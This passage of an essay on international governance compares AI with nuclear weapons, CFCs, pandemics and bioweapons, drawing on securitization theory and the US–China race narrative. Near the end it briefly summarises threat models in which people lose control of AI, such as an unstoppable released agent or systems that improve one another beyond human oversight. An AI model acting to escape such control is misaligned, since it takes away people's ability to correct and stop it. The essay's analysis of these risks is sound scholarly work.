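| Fossil fuels | Very large | Partly | Mostly | Increasingly | Record emissions in 2025 |
| CFCs | Small | No | Mostly | Yes | Almost eliminated |
| Asteroids | Prestige at most | No | No prize to time | Yes | Shared warnings, one deflection test |
| Smallpox | None | No | No prize to time | No prize to separate | Eradicated after a slow start |
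| Covid-19 | None from the virus, large from vaccines | While vaccines were scarce | No | Yes | Fast vaccines, very unequal access |
| Biological weapons, United States | Small (?) | No | Yes | No | Renounced in 1969 |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Large (?) | Partly (?) | Yes | No | Secret programme despite a treaty |
| Mirror life | Small so far (?) | No | Neither has arrived | Mostly | Voluntary restraint by scientists |
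| AI | Very large (?) | Partly (?) | Yes | Partly (?) | Audits and talks, no agreed limits on capability |

Most of the question marks concern what a prize is worth, such as how well deterrence works or what Soviet leaders expected from biological weapons. With AI, people also dispute the hazard. Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026) describes how Jascha Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 papers and found that the idea of AI escaping human control is highly contested and that many bold claims about it lack support.

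States did worst when the prize was large and they couldn't separate it from the hazard, as with the atomic bomb. They did better when the prize was small or a substitute was within reach. Two cases fit this pattern badly. Governments quarrelled over Covid-19 although the virus offered them nothing, and far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than one would expect given the size of that prize.

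The table offers little evidence about timing, because in nearly every case with a prize, the prize came before most of the harm. Exclusiveness is also hard to separate from size, because the most exclusive prizes were large too.

### How much the comparison can prove

Even if each property had only two values, there would be 16 possible combinations, more than the table has rows. The rows also aren't independent. The United States appears in every row except the Soviet biological programme, and Nixon could give up biological weapons partly because he had nuclear ones.

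The cases are also well known and were chosen by hand. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, complain that scholars neglect failed attempts to present something as a threat. Including famous failures only partly solves this problem, because warnings that nobody noticed are still missing. Hatz reports that researchers who compare AI with the bomb also caution that the early nuclear age happened only once and that nobody can rerun it with one thing changed.

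It would also be circular to judge a prize small because a government gave it up, and then to explain the decision by saying the prize was small. The best protection against this is an estimate made before the decision, such as the National Security Council staff's 1969 assessment of biological weapons. There is no comparable document for the Soviet programme.

Comparing similar cases is more informative than looking at the table as a whole. In a single review, Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones for retaliation. The United States accepted limits on HFCs after refusing them on carbon dioxide. In both pairs, the government gave up what its officials or industries valued less.

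### Cost, rivalry, numbers and visible damage

A simpler explanation is that states restrain themselves when doing so costs them little. Orszag and Dinan (2011), commenting on Sunstein's comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, point out that the United States supported ozone controls early but generally opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases. Britain was reluctant about ozone controls but supported greenhouse gas limits. Sunstein attributes the difference to the costs and benefits each country expected at home. The two were close allies, and neither feared that the other would gain power over it by using refrigerants or coal, so cost explains this reversal better than a strategic prize does.

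The weapons cases are different. Nuclear arsenals are expensive, and so was the Soviet biological programme, so both would have been easy to give up if only money had mattered.

Rivalry, the main cause in Sears's theory, explains the dispute over Covid-19 better than the promise of a strategic prize does, because the United States and China blamed each other for a virus that neither wanted. But rivalry can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against smallpox while they were building nuclear missiles to use against each other.

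The number of countries involved only partly explains why some efforts succeeded and others failed. In 1946, an agreement between two governments would have been most of what was needed to control atomic energy, but they failed to reach one. Eradicating smallpox required every country where the disease was spreading to cooperate, and they did. The number of participants probably matters more for the climate, because nearly everyone burns fuel, whereas a few companies made most CFCs.

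Visible damage doesn't reliably produce restraint either. The destruction of Hiroshima was plain to see, and an arms race still followed. People have also acted without visible damage. Governments agreed to phase down HFCs although nobody can see the harm they do, and biologists warned against creating mirror bacteria before any existed. The ozone hole doesn't show whether visible damage leads to restraint, because it appeared shortly before substitutes for CFCs came within reach.

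### Living with a danger forever

Uchaev and Kvartalnov explain the nuclear and climate failures by how people think about time. Modern states assume that history will go on indefinitely. A warning that humanity could end suggests that all peoples share one fate, which makes it harder to justify dividing power among independent states. Governments avoid this conclusion by *eternalizing* the danger, which means reinterpreting it as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this in the atomic energy talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

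Their earlier article, *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2023), describes two ways of doing it. One is to deny that a full-scale nuclear war would be catastrophic. The other is to hope for a technical solution, as the Reagan administration did with its plan for missile defence.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov also compare campaigners. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned of the end of the human race and said that abolishing war would require limits on national sovereignty. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons talks more about law and human suffering, and asks for a treaty that leaves sovereign states as they are. But they mention an awkward exception, the writer Jonathan Schell. In 1982 he warned of extinction and called for an end to the system of sovereign states, but he then tried to show that these states could disarm. Uchaev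 and Kvartalnov suspect he changed his mind because a world state seemed impractical.

The pandemic case suggests that governments resist international control more to protect their sovereignty than to keep a prize. No government wanted the Covid-19 virus, yet the Pandemic Agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. The planetary defence groups can't order anybody to launch a mission either. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan threatened both sovereignty and a prize, so its failure can't show which mattered more.

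Ozone and climate are harder for Uchaev and Kvartalnov to explain. The same sovereign states, with presumably the same ideas about time, nearly eliminated CFCs but not fossil fuels. A factor that is the same in every case can explain why failure is common, but not why some attempts succeed. This also applies to an idea of Sears's, found in a paper abstract in the online tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He suggested that civilizations learn to destroy themselves before they build the political institutions to prevent it, which might be why nobody has found intelligent life elsewhere.

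### Too early, then too late

Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that states have trouble regulating a new technology because they don't know what it will do and only a few of them have it. Those few care mostly about its benefits, while the others worry about the risks or want a share. Both problems ease as knowledge and the technology spread, but by then lock-in makes it hard to change course. Countries therefore start with weak rules and later make them legally binding without making them much stricter.

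Rabitz's main example is nuclear power safety. Within about a year of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states agreed on two treaties, but these covered reporting accidents and helping afterwards, not preventing them. A 1994 convention mostly turned existing voluntary standards into law and provided only weak checks on whether members followed them. No country gains a lead over its rivals by running an unsafe reactor, so this case supports Rabitz's argument over the one about strategic prizes.

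By contrast, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 even though all of Rabitz's obstacles were present: the science was unsettled, a few countries made most of the chemicals it restricted, and industry had used them for decades. The protocol set strict limits, which governments later tightened. The low value of CFCs and the prospect of substitutes explain this outcome better than Rabitz's obstacles do. Rabitz accepts that there will be exceptions, for instance when states can trade concessions on unrelated issues.

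Both explanations predict weak international rules for AI, since its effects are uncertain and a few countries do most of the research. They differ about what should happen as China catches up. On Rabitz's account, agreement should become easier as the gap narrows. If being ahead is the prize, a close race could make each side more reluctant to stop. Rabitz gets some support from a 2025 study, cited by Hatz, in which Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

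Governments may also fail to regulate AI because they can't decide whether it is harmful or protective, even if they don't want an advantage over rivals. Rabitz and Feist describe "ambiguous technologies", which might either cause a problem or help to solve it. Governments can restrict a harmful technology or spread a protective one, but they have no obvious procedure for AI that can both attack software and repair it.

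### Does somebody have to invent the prize?

So far, the comparison has mostly treated a prize as a property of the technology. Securitization theory suggests that if speakers can create a threat in an audience's mind, they may be able to create a prize the same way.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Marc Andreessen, an investor with money in the AI industry, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

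*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents similar language from officials and companies. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that "hostile foreign adversaries" were turning AI into a weapon. When the government asked for input on its AI plan, Amazon replied that open markets and "technological dynamism" would best serve national security.

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China's strategy focuses on long-term development while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. He also helped write the research behind Transformer's article, so the two pieces are not independent evidence. If he is right, some of the American hurry resembles the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States was far ahead of a rival it thought it was chasing.

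But persuasion has limits. The Joint Chiefs tried to keep more of the biological weapons programme and failed. China mentioned asteroids when it sought an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, but didn't get one. The weaknesses that AI models found in cryptography would be useful to a spy however people described them.

Persuasion probably matters most for prizes that nobody has seen yet. Officials can test a code-breaking tool, but they have to judge the value of superintelligence from forecasts. If companies have exaggerated that value, better information about Chinese projects might calm the race, though it might also come too late, as the true count of Soviet missiles did.

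### When a prize helps

A prize can also make cooperation more likely, because leaders pay attention to things that affect their power. The smallpox campaign and planetary defence struggled for money. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have led to presidential summits and a long series of treaties. Trump and Xi have discussed AI in person several times in 2026, which they would hardly have done if AI were only a safety problem.

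A prize also gives states something to trade, such as the help with civilian nuclear technology promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States could not offer a similar bargain over asteroids, but they also did not need one.

Drawing attention to a technology's power can make people both fear it and want it. Unlike a warning that an asteroid could end civilization, a warning that AI could overpower every army on Earth gives governments a reason to want AI as a weapon. Whether the warning leads to restraint depends on whether leaders believe they could control the AI.

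Even shared concern about accidents doesn't remove the rivalry. Hatz cites research by Jeffrey Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple safety advice is easy to pass on, but sharing more complex technology requires close cooperation and trust, because each side risks revealing secrets about its weapons. American and Chinese officials who compare tests of advanced AI models will face the same problem.

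### Is AI easier to explain than climate change?

Some advocates of the humanity narrative think the danger from AI will be easier to address than climate change. Only a few companies and governments can afford to build the most advanced systems, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels. A moratorium on those systems is a fairly clear remedy, and it would disrupt far fewer lives than a rapid end to coal and oil. Several leading AI companies have also said publicly that their technology could threaten humanity, which makes it harder for them to deny the danger later, as oil companies did by casting doubt on climate science for years.

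Cost could also help. If superintelligence requires an enormous government project, states could avoid it by not funding it, which would be much easier than closing power stations that people already depend on.

These are good reasons to think that campaigners could explain the danger more easily, but weaker reasons to think that governments would give up the prize. Governments did not give up the bomb in 1946, when even fewer parties had to agree, the remedy was clear, and some of the bomb's own makers had warned about it. The company statements can also support building AI, since a company can admit that AI is dangerous and then argue that a responsible company should therefore build it first.

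The scientific evidence is also stronger for climate change. Researchers can measure carbon dioxide and the warming it causes, whereas the review by Bareis and colleagues found no comparable scientific agreement about AI escaping control. Solar panels and batteries now provide much of what people want from fossil fuels. But there is no safe substitute for the military superiority that superintelligence would give a country over a rival, except perhaps an assurance that the rival doesn't have superintelligence either.

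The advantage of having few users may not last. A moratorium on future systems would affect few developers today, but it would become harder to defend once companies and armies had made plans that depended on the next model.

### Who would protect humanity?

Hobson and Corry worry about what would follow if campaigners persuaded governments to treat AI as a threat to everyone. Powerful states have often used "humanity" and "civilization" to exclude people they called savages, and have justified wars and interventions as ways of saving lives. Talking about a single humanity also hides differences in who creates a danger and who is most exposed to it.

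Hobson and Corry think this problem is worse when governments treat risks as if they were threats. An enemy army eventually surrenders or goes home, but someone could always build something dangerous, so emergency measures against that possibility could last indefinitely. Their example is a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They say his proposals for a world of very dangerous technologies lead to surveillance of the entire planet.

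The nuclear case gives their concern some support. Baruch spoke for humanity, but Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected his plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see an AI treaty the same way if it froze development while American companies were ahead. It could also see chip controls that way, even if the officials behind them sincerely feared a catastrophe.

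The ozone case suggests that countries can protect everyone without obeying the strongest one. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time and money, and its members strengthened it together without needing emergency powers. But the treaty limited chemicals that were easy to name and replace. A ban on superintelligence might require inspectors in data centres around the world, and a government that controlled those inspectors could learn a great deal about its rivals. Because a promise to act for humanity wouldn't settle Hobson and Corry's question of who decides, the design of the ban would have to settle it.

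### How AI differs from the bomb

The nuclear comparison appears throughout the debate about AI, and Hatz's review collects the common objections to it. AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies lead its development, and software is harder to detect than uranium. Also, no event like Hiroshima has created wide agreement about the danger.

Civilian uses make the AI prize larger and spread it among more people. A government that gave up the bomb in 1946 would have disappointed some generals and scientists, but few other people would have missed it. Giving up advanced AI could mean giving up new medicines and economic growth as well as weapons. Some researchers therefore propose controlling the most advanced chips, as governments control uranium, while leaving ordinary uses alone. Few companies make these chips, which makes control easier, but the chips give off no radiation for inspectors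 to detect. Once someone releases a trained model, others can copy it without making any chips.

Private ownership changes who has to agree to stop a project. Truman's government owned the American bomb project and could have closed it. A president who wanted to stop an AI project today would have to restrain companies that have their own investors and lawyers and could lobby against the decision. But companies can also stop without waiting for a treaty, as three did when the NSA asked them to pause research on code-breaking.

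The most important difference is that an AI catastrophe may not require anyone to decide to attack. Nuclear weapons can also go off by accident, but they don't make plans of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways people could lose control of AI: they might hand over decisions gradually until they couldn't take them back, someone might release an AI agent that nobody could stop, or AI systems might improve one another too fast for people to follow.

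The harm might also be less sudden than a nuclear attack. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares AI to nuclear winter, in which one disruption leads to another in ways that are hard to predict. It points to disinformation and damage to democracy that AI is already causing. If the comparison is right, governments waiting for an AI version of Hiroshima could miss a danger that builds slowly.

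These differences matter because deterrence let governments believe in the nuclear danger and still keep their weapons. But threatening to retaliate can't deter an accident, and an AI system that its owner can't control doesn't protect the owner. A government that fully believed this would have a selfish reason not to build such a system, even if its rival did. It would still want every system it thought it could control, and it might not discover that it couldn't control one until after building it.
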